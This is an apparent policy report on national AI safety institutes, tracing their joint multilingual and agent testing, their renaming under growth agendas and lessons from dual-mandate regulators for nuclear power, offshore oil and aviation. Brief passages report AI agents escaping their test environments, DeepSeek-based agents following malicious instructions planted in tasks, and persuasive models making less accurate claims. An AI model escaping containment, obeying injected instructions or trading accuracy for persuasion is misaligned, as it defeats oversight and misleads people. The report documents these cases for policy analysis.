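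Three joint testing exercises followed within a year. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. Members published the second exercise in February 2025, as the Paris summit opened. It included tests of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore ran the models in ten languages on its own platform, and institutes elsewhere checked and analysed the answers. Some of the Kiswahili answers combined a disclaimer with partial instructions for doing harm.

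The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. In Singapore's tests, two models ran as agents in nine languages, two other models judged their behaviour, and people then checked the results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that the exercise was meant to find problems in the testing methods more than to rate the models. One problem was that the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had founded its own institute that January but had no institution in the network to help with Telugu and Hindi.

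At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. MLex reported the removal of "safety" from the name in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), linked the network's work to public trust, which would help people adopt AI and "deliver new jobs".

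In February 2026 the network's members published eight points of agreement, such as the need to state what a test is for and to include uncertainty estimates, along with five open questions, all of which the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) sets out. In July they met in Seoul, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first guide to good practice. By then the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes had each published an answer to one of the open questions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network still had all ten founding members and no new ones.

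### Did the new theme weaken cooperation?

The institutes kept working together after summit declarations moved from risk to growth. The Paris signatories left the institutes out of their February 2025 statement, but five months later nine of the ten members of the institutes' network ran their first joint tests of agents. The network had its own agenda by then and held its later meetings alongside scientific conferences in San Diego and Seoul, so it didn't need a summit declaration to continue.

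The joint tests do seem to have stopped. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published exercise after the one in July 2025. That gap is about sixteen months, compared with three and five months for the earlier ones. Neither the new name nor the New Delhi declaration can have caused the gap to start, because both came after it began. But members may already have been losing interest in joint safety tests and may have chosen the new name for that reason.

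American politics may also explain part of the change. The United States helped lead the pilot but took no part in the third exercise, which came a month after the Trump administration renamed the American institute. It may have missed the second exercise too. Adan and colleagues count it as a participant, but *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report on the language tests, does not list it as a contributor.

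The United States became visibly active in the network again after it dropped "safety" from its name. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced the February list on an American government website, and the July guide built on NIST's advice about automated testing. The new name may therefore have helped to keep the Americans involved. If so, the change of frame removed part of the network's safety agenda but preserved some of its cooperation.

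That cooperation has narrowed. The Seoul leaders had suggested sharing information about models' risks and monitoring incidents. The February list and the July guide are both about how to run tests, and contain no shared findings about particular models or joint records of incidents. The guide covers automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. It leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a user. Yet these are the tests most relevant to the misuse and loss of control that worried governments at Bletchley.

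The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) refers readers elsewhere for advice on agents, which could be a practical choice. Members explain that new evaluators will probably start with automated tests, and they plan to give agents particular attention in their next round of guidance. The guide's intended readers are better evidence that the growth frame had some effect. The 2024 mission statement was about helping governments and society understand risks, while the 2026 guide is for outside evaluators who help businesses and governments decide how to adopt AI. One of its examples is a company screening job applicants, though another is measuring the risk that criminals will misuse a model for cyber-attacks.

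One weakness in the network's cooperation predates any change of theme. In every exercise, the leading institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya moved from checking Kiswahili answers in the second exercise to designing tests of fraud and phishing in the third, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model in any exercise. They found no such record for Canada either, so national wealth can't be the whole explanation. They propose giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the work.

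## Agencies told to promote and police the same industry

Legislatures, unlike summit declarations, can create legal duties for an AI safety institute. In several industries they have given one agency a dual mandate to promote the industry and protect people from it. In the two-task model, the effect of such a mandate depends on whether the tasks compete and which one earns the agency credit. Historians and investigators have described how these mandates worked in American agencies for nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation. Britain has chosen a milder version that requires regulators to consider economic growth.

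### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology. In 1954 it opened the technology to private companies and gave the commission three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. The country had no urgent need for the electricity. Walker and Wellock (2010) explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that politicians mostly feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, spoke of a "nuclear power race".

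The commission's regulatory staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, separately reviewed each application to build a reactor. The commissioners, who also ran the promotional programme, then decided whether to approve it. They could issue a construction permit while safety questions were still open, as long as the company resolved them before it received an operating licence.

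In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers knew much less about this design than about ordinary water-cooled reactors, and the advisory committee concluded that it did not have enough information to be sure the plant would be safe there. In June, with the review unfinished, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking on 8 August. On 2 August the commissioners approved a conditional permit by three to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted the commissioners would not ordinarily have done so, but thought that waiting might delay "a very important program".

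Congress learned of the committee's doubts because Murray, the dissenter, disclosed them at a budget hearing. The commission refused to give the report to the governor of Michigan. It offered a copy to its congressional overseers, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, only if they kept it confidential.

The Joint Committee was furious, but it had also been pressing the commission to develop nuclear power faster. That year Congress had narrowly rejected a bill, introduced by two committee members, that would have made the commission build six pilot plants. Walker and Wellock think the commissioners saw promotion as more immediate than safety, though not more important, and found it easier to assume that engineers would solve the safety problems than that companies would build the reactors. This fits Biber's prediction that agencies favour the goals whose results their overseers can see.

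The Joint Committee's staff considered splitting the Atomic Energy Commission but advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1957 Congress instead wrote the advisory committee into law, ordered the publication of its reports on licence applications, and required public hearings on every reactor. The commission opposed all three changes but accepted them because the Joint Committee's chairman had attached them to a bill it badly wanted, which added $500 million of government insurance to the $60 million per reactor that private insurers would offer. In 1961 the commission also moved its regulatory staff out of the general manager's office and had their director report directly to the commissioners.

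None of this secured money for safety work. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%, so each employee had four to five times as much work. Operators had experience only with plants of 200 megawatts or less, but by the end of the decade the commission was approving plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts. If a core that size lost its cooling water and melted, it might break through the containment building, so public safety depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had properly tested.

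The commission had planned a test reactor in Idaho to study this problem, but it diverted money from that project and other safety research to develop breeder reactors, despite complaints from the regulatory staff and the advisory committee. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran a small preliminary experiment with an electrically heated core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the original break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result didn't prove that the real systems would fail. The commission nevertheless tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee. At the time, it was asking President Nixon to back the breeder programme, and utilities were demanding faster licences.

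The commission did tighten safety rules when outsiders pushed hard enough. In 1961 it adopted stricter radiation limits after a public controversy over fallout from weapons tests and new advice from expert bodies.

Public hearings on emergency cooling ran from January 1972 to July 1973, and in October 1974 President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which replaced the Atomic Energy Commission with two agencies. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates their start to 19 January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation. The other agency took over research and development, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. Congress acted partly out of concern for safety, but it also wanted to bring scattered energy research together, a year after the 1973 oil embargo.

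### The case against a regulator with no economic purpose

Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission argue that the split produced a regulator with no reason to care whether anyone builds a reactor. President Trump made this case in a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Between 1954 and 1978, he noted, the government authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. The commission has since authorised a fraction of that number, and only two of those have entered commercial operation. He blamed excessive caution, hourly fees that make slow reviews profitable, and radiation models that assume some harm at any dose.

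Trump also pointed out that other sources of energy have risks, such as pollution. A nuclear regulator gets blamed for a reactor accident, but hardly anyone blames it for deaths from a coal plant that stayed open because a utility gave up on a reactor. The regulator can therefore do what Congress asked and still leave the public less safe overall.

The licensing figures are weaker evidence that the regulator's purpose was the problem. Trump's cut-off year, 1978, is three years after the split, so the new commission was already in charge for the end of the productive period. Licensing had also slowed under the old commission, which had a legal duty to promote the industry. The average construction permit took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970. Walker and Wellock attribute the delays to a shortage of staff and to bigger, more complicated plants. After the mid-1970s, utilities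 also faced slower growth in electricity demand, high interest rates and, from 1979, the effects of the Three Mile Island accident.

Congress had already responded to the critics in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. Under section 501, the commission must license nuclear power efficiently and in a way that does not "unnecessarily limit" its use or its benefits to society. The commission can still decide how much safety is necessary, because the law rules out only unnecessary limits. Trump went further, ordering that the commission's mission include "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety" and that it consider economic and national security in licensing decisions. He also set an 18-month limit for deciding on a new reactor and ordered staff cuts, though teams that license new reactors could grow. The commission had until late November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules.

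The order partly reconnects the Department of Energy and the nuclear regulator, but it doesn't recreate the Atomic Energy Commission, because the two remain separate bodies. If the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has tested a reactor design and shown that it works safely, the regulator must limit its review to new risks. The department that develops reactors will therefore settle some of the safety questions. Trump also cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law requires. He couldn't abolish it by order, because Congress had written it into law in 1957.

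### Offshore oil

The Department of the Interior created the Minerals Management Service in 1982, after congressional hearings on inefficiency in offshore operations. One division leased seabed to oil companies and policed safety on the rigs, another collected the government's share of the income, and both reported to the same director. The second division took some payments as oil and gas, which it then sold.

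On 20 April 2010 BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Honigsberg (2011) reports in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* that the Minerals Management Service had issued deepwater permits in breach of its own regulations and granted hundreds of exemptions from them. The presidential commission on the disaster found that the service had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from the start, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The commission also found that the service lacked resources, technical expertise and adequate rules.

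Bob Graham, the commission's co-chair, said that regulators had lacked "the capacity and will" to demand high standards, as reported in the University of Alaska Anchorage's *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (2011). Capacity and will are separate problems. Taking leasing away from a safety agency might make its managers more willing to say no to an oil company, but it doesn't pay for engineers who understand deepwater wells.

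In May 2010 the interior secretary issued an order that began breaking up the service. Revenue collection went to a separate office. By late 2011 one new bureau handled leasing and environmental reviews, and another handled safety and enforcement. Reviews by the department and the presidential commission had both called for separating these two bureaus' functions, according to E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*.

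On 10 July 2026 the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, ended the split by merging the two bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration, as Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. His order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps revenue collection separate. Burgum argued that investigators had traced the disaster mainly to the companies, not to the old service's structure, and that the safety rules written since then remain in force. He also said that having two bureaus meant duplicate managers and computer systems, and that the merger would help the administration pursue "energy dominance".

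Burgum is right that the companies' mistakes caused the blowout, but that doesn't answer the commission's finding about the regulator, which should have been able to catch such mistakes. He accepts that collecting revenue can create a conflict of interest but doesn't apply the argument to leasing, even though selling leases also raises money.

Juliette Kayyem, a homeland security official who worked on the federal response to the spill, told E&E News that in a combined agency the push for licensing "starts to overwhelm". Democrats in Congress asked its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, to investigate the merger. They objected that the administration wanted to cut the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20% while also giving the new agency seabed minerals to lease, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* from Rep. Huffman's office. Burgum has ordered the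 new director to expand the inspection programme and report on it within a year, so evidence about the merger's effect on safety should start to appear in 2027.

### Aviation

When Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration, in 1958, it told the agency both to promote civil aviation and to make it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Critics accused the agency of being too lenient with a fast-growing budget airline. That October Congress removed promotion from the agency's mission and made safety and security its highest priorities.

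The change was mostly in wording. The agency still had a duty to "encourage" civil aviation, and the legislators who negotiated the final text said they wanted to address a public perception of conflict, not to change the agency's organisation or functions.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft. A House committee reported in 2020 that FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's urging, more than twenty years after a 1996 law ended its mandate to promote aviation. The FAA's wider record is much better. US passenger airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. Better cockpit equipment and the sharing of safety data among airlines probably explain more of that than the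 1996 law does.

### Britain's growth duty

Under section 108 of the *Deregulation Act 2015*, British regulators must "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth" when they use certain powers. They must consider the importance of acting only when needed and in a proportionate way, but they can still decide that something else matters more than growth. The *Deregulation Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* cite an earlier review that found regulators treating growth as a subsidiary concern. The duty took effect in March 2017, and ministers extended it to the communications, energy and water regulators in May 2024, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Growth Duty*.

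The National Audit Office surveyed 56 regulators for *Regulating for growth* (2026), and 71% said they had done something differently because of the growth duty. Most of those had discussed it at board meetings, and about a third had changed the criteria they use for decisions. Few reported changing a regulatory decision. In one of the more concrete cases, the energy regulator Ofgem said the duty had contributed to its decision to speed up £28 billion of investment in the electricity grid.

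The auditors couldn't tell whether the duty had increased growth, because the government had neither data nor a definitive list of the regulators the duty covers. They also didn't evaluate the changes regulators made, so the survey can't show whether safety work suffered. The government's working list included the Office for Nuclear Regulation, so Britain's nuclear safety regulator had been required to consider growth for years before Congress passed the ADVANCE Act.

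The duty doesn't apply to AISI. It covers only functions that ministers name in an order approved by both Houses of Parliament, and those functions must come from an Act or from regulations made under one. Ministers set up AISI by their own decision, and no statute gives it any functions. Section 111 of the Act counts "giving guidance" as a regulatory function only where the power to give it comes from legislation, so the guidance AISI publishes doesn't qualify. AISI also isn't on the government's list.

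A law giving AISI the power to demand access to models could bring it under the growth duty, because ministers can apply the duty to that kind of function. Campaigners for a stronger institute might therefore want the same law to state that safety comes first. Even outside the duty, AISI is exposed to a growth agenda, because ministers can change its priorities by announcement, as they did in February 2025. A regulator under the duty can at least point to a statute that sets out its main job.

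Ministers also want a stronger duty. In the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), they promised a Regulating for Growth Bill that would give listed regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive, "a clear, statutory mandate to prioritise growth". Ministers could issue "strategic steers" defining what growth means for each regulator, but regulators would still have to put their core duties first. The bill was not yet law in September, when the chancellor, John Healey, said in HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) that its powers would be ready to use the following year.

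Ministers have started to change how they judge regulators. They have agreed growth goals with the main regulators and now review their performance twice a year, according to the UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026).

### Which arrangements protected safety work

Separate bodies lasted longest when a legislature created them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been separate from the promoters of nuclear power for more than fifty years, and Wellock and Boyle describe how it survived attempts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. The offshore safety bureau lasted less than fifteen years, because one interior secretary created it by order and another could abolish it the same way. It had also stayed in the same department as the leasing bureau. Congress went further with mines in 1977, when it moved safety enforcement by statute from the Department of the Interior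 to the Department of Labor. The Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) treats that move as a precedent for separating safety oversight from resource development. A later legislature can still change the purpose of an agency created by statute, as Congress did with the ADVANCE Act.

Giving the Atomic Energy Commission's regulators their own director in 1961 did less for safety than giving them their own budget would have. The commissioners still controlled the money for both regulation and promotion, and could move it from cooling tests to breeder reactors. The 1974 Act gave the new regulator its own research office. An AI safety institute that shares a budget with a programme for building data centres could have its money diverted in the same way.

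Ranking an agency's duties is cheaper, but the effects are harder to find. Britain's two main financial regulators must support growth and competitiveness, but only as an objective secondary to their main duties. This ranking gives staff an argument to use against their managers, but it doesn't remove the trade-offs. Looser mortgage rules, for example, help more people buy homes but also lead to more repossessions. The National Audit Office criticised the government for pressing regulators to be less cautious without asking departments how much extra risk they would accept.

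Publication may matter most for AI safety institutes, because most of them resemble the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards more than a regulator. The committee could advise against a reactor but couldn't stop it. In 1956 the commission could keep the committee's doubts secret, but after 1957 it had to publish them. The publication rule covered the committee's reports on licence applications but not the commission's own experiments, which is partly why officials could try to keep the 1971 cooling results quiet.

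These cases probably make dual mandates look worse than they are. Investigators studied most of these agencies because something had gone wrong, and combined agencies that work well are rarely investigated. In 1957, the objection to splitting the Atomic Energy Commission was that a separate regulator would struggle to find experts. The same objection could apply to AI, where companies and governments compete for the same researchers.

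Governments can also limit the cost of regulation without giving every safety agency an economic goal. Kingman and Vadera (2026), in *Taming Leviathan*, argue that British departments regulate too much because the costs fall on businesses, consumers and public services rather than on the departments' own budgets. They propose measuring those costs, holding the total flat and creating a body at the centre of government to enforce the limit. A safety regulator could then concentrate on safety while others argued about cost. The case for giving AISI an economic purpose is weaker still, because it has no power to block a model and so can't hold up useful technology in the way critics accuse the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of doing.

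## How national strategies rewrote the institutes' mandates

Most AI safety institutes have no functions set out in law, so their mandate is whatever ministers or officials last put in writing. In Britain those texts include a founding paper, a press release, a statement to Parliament and a letter to a committee. In the United States they include presidential orders, a national plan and a list of tasks on the centre's web page. Officials could add or remove tasks with each new strategy, and the institutes' publications show whether staff then changed their work.

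### Britain's growth plan and the new name

Britain's growth strategy hardly changed the institute at first. In January 2025 the government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, written for it by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and said it would take forward all 50 recommendations. Clifford wrote mostly about data centres, skills and the use of AI in public services, but he also advised ministers to keep supporting the institute and to expand its research on model testing, the basic science of safety and society's resilience. He assigned the promotional work to a new unit, now called Sovereign AI, whose job is to strike deals with companies.

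Kyle changed the remit a month later. He announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's press release, he said that the institute's work "won't change", but the same release announced a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, to study crimes such as making child sexual abuse images with AI. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and would stop focusing on bias and freedom of speech.

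Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled AI Security Institute, Kyle argued that the growth plan could not succeed unless Britain reduced the risks of AI, and that the new name reflected what the team had "always focussed on". The same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that the change met public expectations of such a body. He told her he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. This new instruction is hard to reconcile with the claim that the institute's work won't change. The timing suggests that it was partly a response to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had released its R1 model, with downloadable weights, the month before.

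Some of the additions were smaller than they looked. The partnership with the defence laboratory sounded new in the press release, but Kyle wrote in his letter that the institute's scientists were already working closely with the laboratory on dual-use science.

### Did the work change?

The institute's publications from before the renaming mostly support Kyle. Its February 2024 progress report included a case study on bias in language models, so bias had once been part of its work in practice as well as on paper. But the results it published that May for five models covered chemistry and biology, cyber-attacks, the ability to act as an agent, and safeguards. Late that year, it and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on biology, cyber-attacks, and software and AI development, and also tested the Anthropic model's safeguards. None of these three sets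 of results included bias.

The institute had largely moved away from work on bias months before it was renamed, so the new name seems to describe a choice that managers had already made. The shift began before the July 2024 election and the renaming came after it, so Labour can't have caused the early part of the shift.

The institute's May 2025 research agenda is the best evidence of what happened next. It covers cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, society's resilience and AI's influence on people. It also covers safeguards, alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) and control (limiting the damage a model could do if alignment failed). Only criminal misuse was clearly new. Loss of control stayed on the agenda, as Kyle had said it would. He had warned Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people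 misusing them.

Research on democracy also continued. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at the institute, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In a survey included in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), about a third of respondents had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year. People don't usually associate either subject with a security agency, though Kyle had included "democratic values" among the things the institute would protect.

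The main work the institute lost was therefore on bias, which Kyle said other parts of his department would deal with. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition for ways to reduce bias, and the department's work on AI assurance, which helps organisations check the systems they use. These programmes may be better suited to studying a hospital's software, for example, but they don't give anyone early access to frontier models. If a frontier model marks down job applicants from one ethnic group, no attacker or weapon is involved. The institute could have tested for this before the model's release, but it has now been directed by ministerial statement to focus on other risks.

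### America's institute before and after June 2025

The American institute started with a broader set of jobs. The Commerce Department created it to help carry out Biden's October 2023 order, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). The department wanted it to help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to study new risks and known harms. Its May 2024 strategic vision had three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading safe practices, and supporting the institutions that work on them. At the same time, then commerce secretary Gina Raimondo announced plans for the global network of institutes, according to a US Department of Commerce release.

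Biden had also given the institute a security role. In an October 2024 memorandum he made it the government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary testing. He told it to check whether models could help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out harmful acts autonomously, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. A month later the institute formed a taskforce to study these risks with agencies including the defence and energy departments and the National Security Agency.

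Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office. Three days later he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it, according to the Federal Register (2025). The revocation and review put the institute's founding tasks in doubt.

The first cuts to the US AI Safety Institute's work came before it was renamed. In March 2025, Will Knight reported in *Wired* that NIST had sent a revised agreement to members of the institute's research consortium, which included companies and universities. NIST had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, along with work on labelling synthetic content and tracking where content comes from. It asked members to help reduce "ideological bias" and strengthen America's competitive position.

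Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in late May that officials planned to use that name, and that an early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as the existing institute. Five days later, on 3 June, the US Department of Commerce announced it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The late removal of "safety" suggests that officials weren't basing the body's tasks on its name.

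Lutnick accused earlier policymakers of using national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He then said the centre would make sure that commercial AI stayed secure by "our national security standards". The six tasks in the US Department of Commerce's statement have the same mixture:

- **Kept:** voluntary agreements with developers, tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, guidelines for industry, and joint work with defence and intelligence agencies. The centre's role as industry's "primary point of contact" sounds like a favour to business, but it closely follows Biden's memorandum.
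- **Added:** comparing American AI with that of adversaries, tracking the adoption of foreign systems, looking for backdoors and foreign influence in them, opposing foreign regulation, and helping the United States dominate international standards.
- **Missing:** authentication of AI-generated content, harms to people's rights, and models' ability to act autonomously.

Lutnick's department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the word "demonstrable" could matter as much as the new name. Cyber-attacks, biology and chemistry were only examples, so the department didn't forbid work on autonomy. But the wording makes it difficult to justify work on a risk that nobody has demonstrated, and before the summer of 2026 sceptics could easily have said this of loss of control. The rule is reasonable if the aim is to stop officials from chasing speculative dangers, but it also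 makes an institute slower to study a danger before it causes damage.

Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the rebranded institute as focusing more on the potential of commercial AI while continuing to test for safety and vulnerabilities. That description is fair but omits the task that differs most from the old mandate. Raimondo had wanted the institute to build cooperation with foreign governments, whereas Lutnick wanted it to protect American companies from those governments' rules. An evaluator that also argues against regulation has a role close to the dual mandates of the old nuclear and offshore oil agencies, although the centre had no regulatory power to misuse.

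### The AI Action Plan

In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, Trump stated the purpose of American AI policy more bluntly, calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The centre gained work under the plan, though it might have expected to lose some.

In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, the White House wanted the centre to help a Defense Department research agency make progress on understanding how models reach their answers, controlling them, and making them harder to manipulate. It also wanted the centre to write guidance so that federal agencies could test AI for their own purposes, and to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year. The centre would work with the intelligence agencies to help collect information about foreign frontier projects. According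 to Cybersecurity Dive, it would also work with frontier developers to evaluate national security risks, and with industry on how to respond to AI incidents.

Research on controlling AI had thus returned to the mandate a month after the June statement left it out. The White House argued that models are hard to rely on in defence, where lives are at stake, because nobody fully understands why they give particular answers. Better understanding, it said, would let the country use AI more fully. It did not mention safety in this justification. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Charlie Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI, which studies how law could reduce risks from advanced AI, listed the section on testing frontier models among the plan's strengths. He added that its value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

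The White House's treatment of bias was less consistent. It told NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI. But it also told the centre to test Chinese models for political bias, in the form of censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. This put a version of freedom of speech on the American centre's agenda five months after Britain had removed the subject from its own institute's.

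The centre's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models reported that they repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models used for comparison. Other parts of the evaluation would have fitted the old institute's mandate, such as the finding that agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average twelve times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted in their tasks. The centre also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST's news page.

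In 2026, Trump again combined growth and security in Executive Order 14409. He credited deregulation for investment in AI, then warned of "new national security considerations".

### An order that changed only the words

The "superintelligence" order of 29 September 2026 is a test of what a change of vocabulary does on its own. Trump had suggested the new name to the United Nations General Assembly a week earlier, saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and that the order mentions no other consultation.

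Trump's order changed very little legally. It defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever American law already calls artificial intelligence, and it exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. It covers letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes.

Agencies have applied it unevenly. NIST had retitled its main AI page by the following afternoon, but the page still links to an "AI Risk Management Framework". The Energy Department announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, but half of the twelve projects on its list had "AI" in their names, Giella found. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

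The centre's mandate has not changed in substance. In late November 2026, the list of tasks on NIST's page for the renamed centre, CAISSI, was the June 2025 list with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable difference was that the centre now works with "NIST staff" instead of the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. The centre's new full name also keeps the elements of the old one, but puts innovation before standards.

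The centre's first two papers under the new name, on preparing for incidents and measuring uplift, would have suited the institute of 2024. The agents that escaped their test environments that summer probably influenced the incident paper more than anything Trump said about terminology.

In Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jason Blazakis argues that the change goes well beyond wording. To AI researchers, superintelligence means a system that outthinks the best humans in nearly every field. Some expect it to bring abundance and others fear extinction, so in Blazakis's view Trump has entered that dispute. He may be right about public debate, but his argument is so far a weak account of what the centre does, partly because the administration was already describing AI as a race in 2025. The White House's site for the new term,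 *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, still describes a race that America intends to win.

Trump's order gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, only 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the one in law. If Congress ever adopted the researchers' meaning of superintelligence, laws that now cover all AI might apply to only a few systems, or to none.

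### Other ways of pairing safety with innovation

South Korea has gone furthest in giving its institute a safety mandate inside a law about growth. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, supports data centres and AI companies and also puts duties on businesses that use AI in sensitive areas. A separate article allows the science minister to run an institute that protects people's lives, health and property from AI risks, and lists tasks such as analysing risks and developing evaluation methods. The minister "may" run the institute, so the law doesn't guarantee it will exist. But a minister who wanted it to promote industry instead would have to justify departing from the purpose the legislature gave it.

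Japan's legislature passed a law in May 2025 to promote the research, development and use of AI. The law lets the government investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and offer guidance, but not impose fines. It leaves out Japan's AI safety institute, so the institute still writes guidance under a government decision. The institute's 2024 guide to evaluating AI safety lists fairness alongside security and privacy. Japan has thus kept a broader definition of safety than Britain's while adopting an openly pro-growth law.

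India's institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that pays for computing power, data, skills and start-ups. "Safe and trusted AI" is one of the mission's seven parts, and its early projects included tools to reduce bias and to explain models' decisions. In guidelines published in November 2025, the government adopted "Innovation over Restraint" as one of seven principles and also called for the institute to research risks and test systems. A growth frame does not necessarily push out work on bias. Indian officials consider unfair or inaccurate results in India's languages an obstacle to people using AI, so reducing bias serves both growth and safety.

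In Canada, official language moved towards growth while the Liberals stayed in power, though Mark Carney had recently replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister, which might explain the change. Evan Solomon became the country's first AI minister in May 2025, and a month later he said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". The government's proposed AI law had already lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January. The Canadian institute kept its name and still organised research through a national research council and a research charity. The growth frame affected regulation, which would have cost companies money, much more than it affected a research body that costs them nothing.

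The European Union gave one body the jobs of promoting and regulating AI. According to its first article, the AI Act is meant to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and support innovation. The European Commission organised its AI Office to match, initially with units for AI safety, enforcement, innovation and research excellence. The Office can also fine companies. Unlike the commissioners who ran American nuclear power in the 1950s, its managers have detailed legal duties that they can't set aside to promote the technology faster, although the Commission can propose changes to the law.

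The table sets out the changes. It lists a task as removed only if an earlier text had included it.

| Date | Document | Words of purpose | Tasks added | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | UK founding paper | "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" | Testing, safety research, sharing information | None |
| January 2025 | UK AI Opportunities Action Plan | Growth and wider use of AI | More of the existing research | None |
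| February 2025 | UK renaming | "serious AI risks with security implications" | Criminal misuse; testing models from any country | Bias, freedom of speech |
| May 2024 | US strategic vision | "advance the science of AI safety" | Spreading safe practices, supporting a network of institutes | None |
| October 2024 | US national security memorandum | National security | Main contact for company testing; tests of weapons, cyber and autonomous abilities | None |
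| March 2025 | US consortium agreement | Competitiveness | Reducing "ideological bias" | Fairness, labelling synthetic content |
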